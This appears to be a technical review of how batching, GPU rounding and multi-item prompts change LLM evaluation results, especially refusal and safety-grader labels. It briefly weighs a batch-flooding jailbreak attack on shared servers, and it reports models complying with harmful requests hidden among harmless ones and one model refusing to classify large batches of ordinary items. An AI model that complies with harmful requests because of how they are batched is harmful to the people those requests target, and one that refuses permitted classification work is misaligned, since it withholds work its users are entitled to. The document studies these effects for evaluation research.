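| Benchmark | Batch size 8 | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| MATH500 | 86.2% | 87.4% | 86.4% |
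| LiveCodeBench-Easy | 73.1% | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| LiveCodeBench-Medium | 28.9% | 28.2% | 29.6% |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard | 6.1% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| All 1,041 problems | 61.9% | 62.3% | 62.1% |

Accuracy doesn't rise or fall consistently on any of the five benchmarks. The combined accuracy figures differ by less than 0.8 points, and each could have a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points across repeated attempts at the problems. A real change of one point could still go undetected in these data.

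The sampled runs show no reliable trend in accuracy as batch size grows. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's AIME'24 accuracy fell from 44.8 to 44.5 to 42.9 percent as the batch grew when Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 runs, but rose from 42.3 to 42.4 to 43.5 percent when they averaged 64. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 0.9 points on MATH500 between batch sizes 8 and 32, which is within the noise for four runs, and neither reasoning model showed a steady trend on that benchmark. The appendix figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the same test repeat those of another model, apparently by mistake, so they can't show whether its accuracy changed with batch size.

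In these data, BF16's larger rounding errors did not consistently raise or lower scores. They could do so if near-ties favoured right answers over wrong ones, or the reverse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 1.0 point higher in BF16 than in FP32 on MATH500 but 1.2 points lower on AIME'24 with 64 runs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's averages differed by less than half a point on both benchmarks. The accuracy data cover only batch sizes from 8 to 32 and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

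Users of evaluation software have reported larger differences. In *Batch Inference causes degraded performance*, tanliboy ran Gemma-2-9b-it on IFEval, a test of instruction following, with the LM Evaluation Harness. Under strict scoring, the model followed every instruction in 66.4 percent of prompts at batch size 1, and tanliboy reports significantly worse results at batch size 32. In another Hugging Face discussion, *gsm8k score largely different from local run*, a user got 58.60 percent on GSM8K at batch size 8, while a public leaderboard listed 54.89 percent for the same model. The user had also turned off the KV cache, and the software may have differed in other ways. Such differences could easily matter more than batch size. Verma cites a 2026 survey in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five inference engines.

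The clearest case of a score that rises with batch size comes from a reward model, which rates answers instead of writing them. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that the model scored 0.429 at batch size 1, 0.476 at 2 and 0.480 at 3. If the score is the share of comparisons that the model gets right, at least 4.7 percent of them must have flipped between the first two runs, nearly all in the same direction. Rounding is an unlikely cause, because it should affect only near-ties and push them both ways. A fault in how the software pads or cuts texts is more plausible, because most of the change came between batch sizes 1 and 2, where padding first becomes necessary.

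## Controlled experiments on refusals and other safety labels

Refusals could be more sensitive to batching than answers to mathematics problems, because the first few words of a reply often settle whether the model refuses. Kadadekar (2026) tested this in four experiments, Studies A to D, in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, which was accepted by an ICML workshop. Kadadekar knew of no earlier work that had answered the question directly. Three technical reports from the same project describe Studies A, B and C in more detail, but they cover the same data, so they aren't independent confirmation.

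The studies used greedy decoding in vLLM with FP16 weights and drew on the same sets of prompts. In Study C, 468 prompts tested safety:

- 100 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench
- 120 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past safety training
- 198 questions from BBQ, a test for social stereotypes
- 50 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions.

Another 485 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge tested capability. More than half of the "safety" labels therefore concern stereotypes or misconceptions, not refusals.

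### Study A: three small models

Study A ran Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B at batch sizes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. It counted a flip whenever a prompt's label at a larger batch size differed from its label at batch size 1. These runs and some smaller tests produced 31,410 scored answers. Labels flipped in 0.51 percent of the safety comparisons and 0.14 percent of the capability comparisons. If Study A used as many prompts as Study C, those rates correspond to 36 safety flips and 10 capability flips.

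In the main sweep, the software sent groups of requests at once and relied on the server to batch them. As a check, Kadadekar also sent prompts as a single list, which makes vLLM compute them together. This gave a safety flip rate of 0.80 percent and, according to Kadadekar, 99.4 percent agreement with the main sweep about which answers flipped. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because flips are so rare that two sets of safety flips at these rates would agree on 98.7 percent of prompts even if no prompt flipped in both.

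### Scoring errors in the flip counts

Kadadekar manually reviewed 63 candidate flips and found that the model's behaviour had changed in 17 of them. In the other 46, the automatic scorer had made a mistake, for example by giving two refusals different labels because their wording differed.

The scorer used regular expressions (text patterns) to look for phrases such as "I can't". *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) reports that the patterns matched only straight apostrophes, so the scorer labelled a refusal with a curly apostrophe as compliance. This produced five false flips on one AdvBench prompt, at several batch sizes, and all five looked like a loss of safety.

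Fixing this error reduced the number of flagged safety flips from 49 to 44, of which 26 were towards less safe responses and 18 towards safer ones. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 29 percent of the time (p = 0.29). The report also gives a significant result for harmful requests alone, with 13 of 17 flips towards compliance (p = 0.049), but those 17 appear to include the five false flips. Without them, 8 of 12 flips were towards compliance (p = 0.39). No flips remained on AdvBench, the set with the most plainly harmful requests.

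Kadadekar estimates a corrected flip rate of about 0.16 percent. Multiplying 0.51 percent by 17/63 gives 0.14 percent, so the published estimate probably uses the higher rate from before the apostrophe fix. Either figure is close to the 0.14 percent for capability questions, which are simpler to score because the software only has to extract a letter. Study A therefore provides little evidence that safety labels are more fragile than capability labels.

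The corrected rate is uncertain too. Only one person reviewed the candidates, and reviewing only flagged answers can remove false flips but can't find real flips that the scorer missed. The scorer may have missed many, since a second model agreed with it on only about 67 percent of a sample of answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.14.

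A smaller rerun found flips in 1.68 percent of safety comparisons and 0.42 percent of capability comparisons. These rates are higher than in the original run, as expected, because some of the 187 prompts per model were chosen for having flipped in that run or having scores near the boundary. The rerun shows that flips recur on the same kind of GPU, but it can't confirm how common they are.

### Study B: fifteen models

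Study B, described in Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), extended the batch-size sweep to 15 models from nine families, most with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Safety labels flipped in 0.75 percent of comparisons and capability labels in 0.80 percent, a ratio of 0.94. Safety labels flipped more often than capability labels in the first seven models (0.63 against 0.47 percent) but less often in the eight added later (0.85 against 1.09 percent).

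Study A's higher rate for safety labels thus seems to depend on the models. In Study B, the same three models again had more safety flips (44) than capability flips (14), even though they ran on a different GPU. But both studies used automatic scoring, so scoring errors could explain much of the gap in each.

Flip rates ranged from 0.00 percent for TinyLlama-1.1B to 2.39 percent for Phi-2. A low rate doesn't always mean that refusals are stable, because a model that rarely refuses has few refusals that could flip. Batch size made little difference. The first seven models together had 19 safety flips at each of batch sizes 2, 8, 16 and 32, and 28 at batch size 4.

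Across those seven models, the text of about 12 percent of answers differed from the answer at batch size 1, ranging from 6 percent for Llama-3.2-1B to 25 percent for Phi-3.5-mini. Only one in 24 of the changed answers also changed its label.

Kadadekar recommends the share of changed answers as a warning sign, because its correlation with the safety flip rate was 0.909 across the 15 models. Some correlation is inevitable, since a label can't flip unless the text changes. The correlation stays between 0.79 and 0.93 when any one model is dropped, but it may be largely due to the most unstable models. A calculation from the published rates gives a correlation of 0.66 for the first seven models, but only 0.12 for the other six when Phi-3.5-mini is excluded. Comparing texts could therefore identify a very unstable model, but it may not distinguish among the others. The check is still easy to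 run, because it needs no grader.

The type of safety training didn't predict the flip rate. Average rates for the four types ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 percent (p = 0.942). An earlier version of the analysis had shown an effect (p = 0.008), but three of its four types had only one model each, and it treated every prompt as an independent observation. As a result, differences between individual models appeared to be differences between types of training.

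### Study C: different neighbours in the batch

Study C tested whether the other requests in a batch affect a model's refusals. If they did, an attacker could flood a shared server with jailbreak prompts and weaken the model's refusals for other customers. The three models from Study A answered each safety prompt alone and in batches with seven other requests. The other requests were harmless prompts, jailbreak prompts, a mixture of the two, or prompts that models usually refuse.

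Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) found that no model's refusal rate in any batch differed from its solo rate by more than 1.1 percentage points. Kadadekar describes this as no aggregate effect at a sensitivity of 4.7 points, the smallest difference that the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting. But that calculation doesn't account for the use of the same prompts in every condition. Comparing the conditions prompt by prompt is more sensitive. When the lab did this, it found that refusal rates were 0.4 to 0.8 points lower in batches than alone, with uncertainty intervals that exclude zero for all four kinds of batch.

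Most of the flips were in the less safe direction.

| Other requests in the batch | Flips to less safe | Flips to safer | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Jailbreak | 9 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Mixed | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Usually refused | 8 | 3 | 0.227 |

Kadadekar's headline figure of 28 unsafe flips out of 31 leaves out the last row. With that row included, the count is 36 out of 42. The lab retracted a first version of the report, which called the result a clean null, and then added the test of direction after seeing the data.

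The 42 flips are not independent, because all four conditions share one solo run and the same prompt can appear in every row of the table. The lab's comparisons between conditions imply that at least 14 different combinations of prompt and model flipped to less safe, and at most 4 to safer. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3 percent of the time, compared with about 3 times in a million for the raw split of 36 to 6. Repeated counting therefore exaggerates the evidence but doesn't fully explain the imbalance.

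The content of the other requests in the batch had no visible effect. Between the harmless batch and the three others, 14 labels flipped towards less safe and 12 towards safer, as the rounding explanation predicts.

The test of neighbours was weak, though, because the lab could confirm that a prompt had shared a batch with its intended neighbours in only 22.1 percent of the cases it checked. If all the others ran alone, a real 10-point drop in the refusal rate would appear as only 2.2 points. The difference between solo and batched runs would shrink in the same way, so the true gap could be up to 4.5 times the measured 0.4 to 0.8 points.

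### Study D: the same prompts with batch-invariant kernels

Study D reran 55 flips from Study A on an H100. With standard vLLM, 22 of the 55 labels flipped and 25 texts changed. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels or texts changed.

This is strong evidence that rounding caused these 22 flips, because the two runs differed only in the kernels. The experiment doesn't show how common flips are, since all 55 cases had flipped before. The other 33 didn't flip on the H100 even with standard kernels. Some may have been near-ties that came out differently on the new GPU.

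Only 15 of the 22 flips went in the same direction as in Study A, so the other seven presumably went the opposite way. If a prompt flips from refusal to compliance on one GPU and from compliance to refusal on another, the model must have answered differently on the two GPUs even when the prompt ran alone.

### Why Studies B and C point in opposite directions

In Study B, flips towards refusal outnumbered flips towards compliance by 159 to 81, while in Study C flips towards compliance were much more common. Banterhearts Research Lab suggests that the smallest models have softer refusals and that Study B's larger models behaved differently. The lab's own results for the three models in both studies contradict this.

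| Experiment | GPU | Flips to less safe | Flips to safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, three models | RTX 4080 Laptop | 26 | 18 |
| Study C, same three models | RTX 4080 Laptop | 36 | 6 |
| Study B, same three models | RTX PRO 6000 | 7 | 36 |
| Study B, all 15 models | RTX PRO 6000 | 81 | 159 |

The same models tended to flip in opposite directions on different GPUs. Llama-3.2-1B is the most extreme case. In Study A, all ten of its flagged flips were in the less safe direction, although the apostrophe error may account for up to five of them. In Study B, all 11 of its flips were in the safer direction.

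The reversal also counts against the lab's explanation of the unsafe lean in Study C. The lab proposes that these models have more near-tied refusals than near-tied compliant answers, so small errors turn more refusals into answers than answers into refusals. If that were a stable property of the models, the lean should have been in the same direction on both GPUs.

A more likely explanation is that each study compares every batched run with a single solo run. Suppose a model has 20 prompts on which refusing and complying are nearly tied, and rounding decides each one with equal odds. In the solo run, the model happens to refuse 14 of them. In a batched run, about half of the 20 change, so on average seven refusals become answers and three answers become refusals. If this happens at each of five batch sizes, the total is 35 flips against 15. A simple test would give a p-value below 0.01,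 yet the whole imbalance comes from the 14-to-6 split in the solo run. A split at least that uneven in either direction would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. On another GPU, the solo run could just as easily refuse only 6 of the 20, and the imbalance would reverse.

Study D's apparent reversals fit this explanation, since they imply that solo answers changed between GPUs. The explanation is still unproven, because Studies B and C may also have used different versions of vLLM, and scoring errors can be biased in one direction, as the apostrophe error was. A direct test would repeat the solo runs on several GPUs and check whether the direction of the flips changes with the solo answers.

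Repeated counting also makes the result for all 15 models look stronger than it is. The lab reports a p-value of one in a million for the split of 159 to 81, but each model's response to a prompt could be counted as a flip at up to five batch sizes. In the extreme case where every prompt that flipped did so at all five, the 240 flips would come from only 48 prompt-model pairs. A split of 32 to 16 among those pairs has a p-value of about 0.03. If scoring errors were as common as in Study A's manual review, there would be even fewer real flips.

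These results suggest that batching can cause a recurring shift on a particular setup, but they don't support a general claim that it makes models less safe or more cautious. A laboratory that measures a refusal rate one request at a time and then serves the model in batches could find the same small difference every time, because each way of running the model repeats its own rounding errors. This bias would be specific to that GPU, model and set of prompts. Subtracting a standard correction wouldn't help, because another GPU might need the opposite one.

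Even if every flip went in the same direction, the effect on the score would be limited. At the average rate in Study B, 75 of the laboratory's 10,000 labels would flip, which could move the refusal rate by at most 0.75 points. At Phi-2's rate, the limit would be 2.4 points. For the three models that both studies tested, the net shift in Study B was 0.4 points towards safer labels.

### Larger models

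A supplement to Study B covers three models beyond the 15 models, each with 7 to 15 billion parameters. Banterhearts Research Lab reports that these models' safety labels flipped in 0.34 percent of comparisons, about half the rate for the first seven models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell steadily as model size increased.

| Model | Safety flip rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68% |
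| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.30% |

The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from one model family, with one model at each size. The lab also lost the raw files when its cloud session disconnected, so nobody can rescore the answers. Flips went mostly towards refusal, 15 to 5, as they did on the same GPU in the main study.

These experiments don't show how often refusals flip in the much larger models that laboratories now evaluate. Kadadekar excludes very large models, models spread over many GPUs and random sampling from the paper's conclusions. Studies A and B also limited answers to 256 tokens. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it refuses or complies has far more chances to diverge, as the mathematics results showed.

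### Comparison with other sources of variation

Random sampling changes many more safety labels than Kadadekar found with batching. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers.

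That range isn't directly comparable with Kadadekar's rates, because a prompt's label has many more chances to change over 20 runs than between two. The third label also adds ways for a label to change, since a move from refusal to a hedged answer counts. A closer comparison is Larsen's finding that a single answer's label differed from the majority label of the 20 for 7.6 percent of prompts. On the laboratory's 10,000 prompts, that would be 760 labels, compared with 16 at Kadadekar's corrected rate for batching.

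Larsen's results also depend on the grader. When Llama-3.1-70B graded the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 32 percent of prompts changed label; when Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the same answers, 27.3 percent did.

Kadadekar's low rates may not apply everywhere. In Larsen's experiment, 9.5 percent of prompts changed label at least once over five runs at temperature 0, where the seed should have no effect, compared with 19.6 percent at temperature 1. The 9.5 percent figure appears to be for Llama-3.1-8B. Larsen suggests that GPU arithmetic may be responsible. Changing batches are a plausible cause because the experiment ran on vLLM, but it didn't vary batch size deliberately, so it can't separate batching from other causes. The three labels and the model grader could also explain part of the gap between 9.5 percent and Kadadekar's rates.

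Compressing a model's weights can affect its safety score much more than batching does. In the rerun of Study A, *Technical Report 138 v2* also tested compressed versions of the three models on 55 harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B's safety score fell from 80 percent with 8-bit weights to 20 percent with 2-bit weights. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from 98 to 60 percent. Testing one compressed version of a model and deploying another could therefore cause an error many times larger than any shift from batching in these studies.

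## Experiments that put several test items into one prompt

In the experiments described so far, each prompt contained one item, so batching could affect only the arithmetic. Putting several items in one prompt changes the model's input, which can change far more labels than rounding does. Evaluators still use multi-item prompts because they pay for the instructions once per prompt instead of once per item.

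### The saving in tokens

Suppose a grader needs 1,500 tokens of instructions and examples, and each item adds 100 tokens. With S tokens of shared text, q tokens per item and k items per prompt, the input per item is

S/k + q.

That comes to 1,600 tokens with one item per prompt, 250 with 10 and 130 with 50.

Prompt caching reduces the same cost while keeping each item in its own prompt. If cached text costs a fraction c of the normal input price, a single-item prompt costs the same as cS + q ordinary tokens. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) notes that this is cheaper per item than an uncached prompt with k items whenever c is below 1/k. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text on most models and a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5, so caching alone matches the per-item cost of an uncached prompt with 10 or 20 items, respectively. The table gives the cost per item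 in ordinary input tokens.

| Items per prompt | No caching | Cached text at a tenth | Cached text at a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 250 | 175 |
| 10 | 250 | 115 | 108 |
| 50 | 130 | 103 | 102 |

At Opus 5.5's standard price, the input for 10,000 items would cost $64 with one item per prompt, $10 with 10 and $5.20 with 50. Caching the shared text would reduce the cost of single-item prompts to $7, so 50-item prompts would save less than $2 more than caching does. The $7 figure assumes that the shared text comes before the item, is long enough for the model to cache, and produces a cache hit every time. A laboratory's own server can reuse shared opening text of any length at almost no cost.

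Multi-item prompts usually save little on output, because the model still has to write every answer. They therefore suit graders, which read a lot and write a few tokens, better than models that write long answers. They can also save time. In *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, Qu, Madden and Li (2026) derived the best number of documents per prompt for database operations that run a language model over documents, and reported up to 14 times lower latency with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

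### How items can affect one another

A model writes its answers in order, so its answer to the twelfth item can depend on every item in the prompt and on its first eleven answers. Earlier answers can act as worked examples, which *Auto-Demo Prompting* (2024) tries to exploit. *SCBO* (2026), a method for predicting survey answers, treats the grouping and order of questions as choices that affect accuracy.

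Sending test items in separate requests doesn't always isolate them from each other. *QSTN* (2025), a tool for giving questionnaires to language models, can ask questions in separate contexts, all in one prompt, or one after another in the same conversation. In a shared conversation, each question is a separate request, but the model still sees the earlier questions and answers.

A model can also skip an item. If it skips the seventh of 25 and the software matches answers by order, the next 18 answers are assigned to the wrong items. *UNICBench* (2026), a counting benchmark, puts all the questions about a document into one prompt and tells the model to give exactly as many answers as there are questions. Numbering the answers is safer because the software can then detect a gap.

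Refusals are harder to handle. Suppose 40 percent of the laboratory's prompts are harmful, the model refuses exactly those, and the evaluator groups the prompts at random in fives. If one harmful item made the model refuse all five, the refusal rate would rise from 40 to 92 percent, because only 0.6⁵, or 8 percent, of the groups contain no harmful item. Conversely, *Safety in Batches?* (2026) finds that a model may comply with a harmful request among harmless questions even though it would refuse that request alone.

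### The first experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested putting several questions into one prompt in 2023, using ten datasets of commonsense, arithmetic and language questions and mainly OpenAI's Codex. Every prompt had 12 worked examples. If examples and questions are equally long, a model given b questions per prompt processes the equivalent of (12 + b)/b questions for each one it answers, which is 13 when the prompt has one question and 3 when it has six. They measured savings of up to fivefold.

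Accuracy rose on four datasets and fell on six. The changes ranged from a gain of 3.0 points on GSM8K to a loss of 4.0 on AQuA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, and averaged a loss of about one point. These figures overstate how well the method works, because Cheng and colleagues used the best group size for each dataset. When they varied the group size on five datasets, accuracy on four of them dropped sharply at six questions per prompt.

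Batching reduced accuracy more for longer items. On questions about tables, accuracy fell most steeply as more questions were added to the prompt when the table text averaged 216 tokens, compared with 24 or 58. This matters for graders because the answers they read can easily be longer than 216 tokens.

Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024), in *BatchPrompt*, tested larger groups and placed each item in every position in the prompt. Accuracy varied considerably by position. In one example, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was given a passage and asked whether the Song of Songs is in the Old Testament, which the passage answered. The model's answer was yes when the item was in position 1, 6 or 12, and no when it was in position 4 or 8.

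Their remedy was to repeat each prompt with the items in a new order and take the majority answer for each item. The table shows accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions from the reading test BoolQ.

| Questions per prompt | GPT-3.5, one order | GPT-3.5, nine orders | GPT-4, one order | GPT-4, nine orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% | – | 90.6% | – |
| 16 | 77.5% | 81.3% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| 32 | 70.0% | 77.8% | 87.8% | 90.9% |
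| 64 | – | – | 72.8% | 86.3% |

Voting restored GPT-4's accuracy at 32 questions per prompt, but nine rounds of voting can use more tokens than asking each question alone. Lin and colleagues therefore had the model label each answer as confident or not, and stopped voting on a question after two confident, identical answers in a row. About 80 percent of questions needed only two rounds. With 32 questions per prompt and up to five rounds, GPT-4 got 90.9 percent right with 27 percent of the input tokens that single-question prompts needed.

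### Accuracy on newer models

Newer models can handle many more items per prompt. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets that human coders had already labelled, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. Six of the eight lost less than two points of accuracy at 100 tweets per prompt, while token costs fell by over 80 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000.

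The other two models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points in the largest groups, and the software often couldn't read their output. GPT-5-nano also sometimes refused to classify large groups, so the researchers added an instruction to comply. Adding such an instruction in a refusal test would change the behaviour being tested.

Pipal and colleagues also asked for several labels per tweet. With 25 tweets per prompt, asking for 10 labels instead of one lowered scores by at most 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5-nano. Asking for 25 labels lowered scores by between 1.6 and 6.1 points for seven of the models. Scores didn't fall this way when prompts of the same length asked for only four labels, so the extra labelling seems to have caused the drop.

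Multi-item prompts can also reduce the output of reasoning models. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, gave OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 up to 15 questions at a time from the same benchmark. The average number of reasoning tokens per question fell from 2,950 to 710, and average accuracy rose from 75.0 to 78.2 percent.

Batching improves the scores but makes them harder to interpret. Some questions asked alone were scored as wrong because the model ran out of tokens while reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues also report that the models picked up patterns from earlier questions and used them on later ones. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's gain came from SciTab, a test of claims about scientific tables, where accuracy rose from 71 to 97 percent. A capability test in this format measures a model that reasons about a quarter as much per question and may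 get hints from the other questions in the prompt.

### Labels that change while accuracy holds

Stable accuracy doesn't mean that individual labels are stable. If two runs have error rates e₁ and e₂ and make the same errors on a share e₁₂ of the items, the share of yes-or-no labels that differ between them is

e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂.

Two runs that are each wrong on 20 percent of items, with 13 percent wrong in both, differ on 14 percent of labels. Pipal and colleagues used only one random order of the tweets, so their experiment can't show how many labels depended on the grouping.

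Xie and Alanwar tested five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models rated 2,000 social-media comments for harm and 2,000 short science answers for correctness, first one at a time and then in random groups of 25. Regrouping the items at random changed 11 to 22 percent of the yes-or-no decisions. Rewording the instructions or renaming the item labels changed at most 8.4 percent.

The experiment also allows a direct comparison between the effects of regrouping items and rounding. Running the same 25-item prompts one at a time instead of in an inference batch changed only 0.5 to 2.1 percent of decisions. Regrouping the items changed at least eight times as many decisions for every model and both tasks.

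These changes barely showed up in AUROC, the usual accuracy check. AUROC is the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It changed by between −0.033 and +0.010 compared with single-item grading. The table shows four of the models on the harm task.

| Model | AUROC, alone → in groups | Comments flagged as harmful, alone → in groups | Decisions that differ |
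|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.781 → 0.777 | 58% → 60% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.827 → 0.835 | 49% → 31% | 19.7% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.824 → 0.834 | 59% → 43% | 19.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.805 → 0.772 | 48% → 48% | 16.1% |

With Gemma-4 as the grader, batching would lower the reported rate of harm by 18 points, even though Gemma-4's AUROC improved slightly. With GLM-4, the rate would stay the same, but about one in six decisions would change.

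Larger models were only somewhat more stable. In four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, regrouping the comments changed 6 to 15 percent of decisions. In three of the four, the share of comments flagged was 9 to 17 percentage points lower when comments were judged in groups than when they were judged alone. Xie and Alanwar didn't run the main experiment on the leading commercial models, which may be more stable.

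*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) found the same pattern in models that score several search results in one prompt. Five scorers had nearly equal ranking quality, but when the results came in a different order, the sets of results scoring above a threshold overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means identical sets.

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, tested larger and commercial models on a different task. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini decided which of 6,642 studies belonged in five literature reviews, both one at a time and 20 per prompt. Grouping changed 5.6 to 26.7 percent of Llama's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3 to 14.0 percent of GPT-5-mini's. Some of GPT-5-mini's changes may be sampling variation, because Pipal and colleagues report that the model can't run at temperature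 0.

In one review, Llama's score on a measure that penalises missed studies most heavily rose from 0.37 to 0.46, although 85 of its decisions on individual studies became wrong and only 29 became correct. The score rose because the model included more studies, and 29 of the added studies were relevant.

The direction of the shift also depended on how many studies were relevant. In the four reviews where at most 17.4 percent were relevant, Llama's inclusion rate was 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points higher when it screened studies in groups than when it screened them alone. In the fifth, where 53 percent were relevant, the rate was 25.3 points lower. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to include a middling share of the studies in each prompt. This is a hypothesis, since only one of the reviews was balanced, but the effect would be a serious problem for a safety grader. A grader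 that behaved like Llama would overstate a harm rate near 3 percent by about 8 points and understate one near 53 percent by about 25 points, shrinking the gap between the two models by about 33 points.

### Order, position and neighbours

To separate the effects, Xie and Alanwar changed a test item's position, the order of the other items, or the set of items in the prompt. They analysed the results on an underlying scale of scores, with a cut-off that turns each score into a decision. The order of the other items accounted for 42 to 69 percent of the variation between groupings, the item's position for 9 to 32 percent, and the choice of other items, whatever their order, for 11 to 22 percent. Items in the first position were the most stable, because the model had not yet written any labels.

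They also edited the graders' output partway through. Replacing the earlier labels with those from another group but keeping the texts changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions on the next item. Replacing the other items' texts but keeping the labels changed 9 to 26 percent. Both the other texts and the graders' earlier labels therefore affect their decisions.

Voting over reordered prompts, as in *BatchPrompt*, removed less of this variation than its effect on accuracy suggests. Nine orders still left 52 to 60 percent of the flips between two groupings, at nine times the cost. Reordering can't remove the effect of which items share the prompt. Flips also fall more slowly than the variation in scores. If grouping contributes a small share D of the variance and the cut-off is at the median, the share of decisions that flip is approximately

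√(2D)/π.

A 1 percent share of the variance flips 4.5 percent of decisions. Even if the evaluator averaged scores instead of counting votes, cutting that variance to a ninth would leave about a third of the flips.

Taking the majority decision over different groupings doesn't reproduce single-item grading either. The majority over 15 random groupings still differed from the single-item decision on 8.4 to 17.8 percent of items, compared with 10.9 to 19.8 percent for one grouping. Most of the disagreement is therefore systematic. However, in four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority matched the human label more often than the single-item decision did on the items where the two disagreed.

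Smaller groups help only a little. With five items per prompt, 9 to 16 percent of decisions differed from single-item grading, compared with 12 to 23 percent with 50 items. In the earlier token example, five items per prompt would cost 400 tokens per item, which is more than single items cost with caching.

### Use in a safety evaluation

Multi-item prompts are a poor way to test a model's refusals if its users normally send one request at a time, because they test how the model responds to a mixture of requests. Neither a larger test set nor more runs would correct that. The method makes sense if the evaluator wants to know how the model handles such mixtures. Capability benchmarks can also use it to compare models under the same format, but the scores aren't interchangeable with those from single-question prompts.

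Batching is easier to justify for graders, especially when the labels are clear-cut. In Xie and Alanwar's third task, predicting star ratings from customer reviews, regrouping changed only 2.9 to 3.9 percent of decisions about whether a review had at least four stars. A grader that only has to spot outright refusals may be similarly stable, but separating hedged answers from partial refusals is more like the harm task. A model's confidence doesn't reliably predict which decisions will be stable. When harm comments or science answers were regrouped, 6 to 21 percent of the decisions that models were sure about when grading each item alone still flipped.

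Before grading in groups, the laboratory should therefore grade a random sample both individually and in groups. Hida and colleagues recommend such a check for each literature review. Here, the laboratory should run one for each model under test, since the shift may depend on how often that model refuses or causes harm. It needs to measure both the net change in the score and the number of changed labels. GLM-4's rate did not change, so it would pass a check of the score alone, and Gemma-4's 18-point drop would be missed if the laboratory checked only AUROC.

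A laboratory can adjust the cut-off so that grouped grading flags as many items as single-item grading does. This can correct the overall rate, but many individual labels will still differ. Those differences may be acceptable in a rough average over thousands of answers, but not when the laboratory wants to find which answers were harmful or compare two models item by item. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt.

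A similar choice arises when a grader checks one answer against several criteria. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared one call per criterion with one call for all of them, using medical and scientific answers. They conclude that grading procedure, including this choice, substantially affects the quality of the judgments. They measured accuracy as agreement with a majority vote of three stronger models, not with human labels. If the criterion comes last in the prompt, separate calls can share a cached copy of the instructions and the answer, which removes much of the cost advantage of a single call.

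## What has been observed on hosted services

An evaluator who sends a hosted model the same prompt ten times can compare the answers, their lengths and how long they took, but the provider doesn't disclose how many other requests shared each inference batch, which chip ran the batch or which kernels the server used. Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so two identical requests may run on different kinds of hardware.

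Repeated calls to a hosted service measure the combined effect of batching, hardware, software updates and any setting that the provider ignores. They can show how much scores vary in practice, but not that batching is the cause.

In a small test reported in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), researchers re-sent three requests to a hosted model at temperature 1 with a fixed random seed, which should make sampling repeatable. None of the four pairs of calls they could compare matched, whereas all 34 repeated calls matched on a server they controlled. Either batching or a provider silently discarding the seed could have caused the mismatches. OpenAI provides a code called system_fingerprint to help users spot changes on its servers (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, *Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026), but none of the responses in this test included one.

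### Greedy requests repeated ten times

*Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) tested five hosted models on eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions each. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o ran through OpenAI's API, and Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B through Together AI's. Each model did each task ten times with worked examples in the prompt and ten times without, always at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The study began as a 2024 preprint, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, but the published runs date from February 2025.

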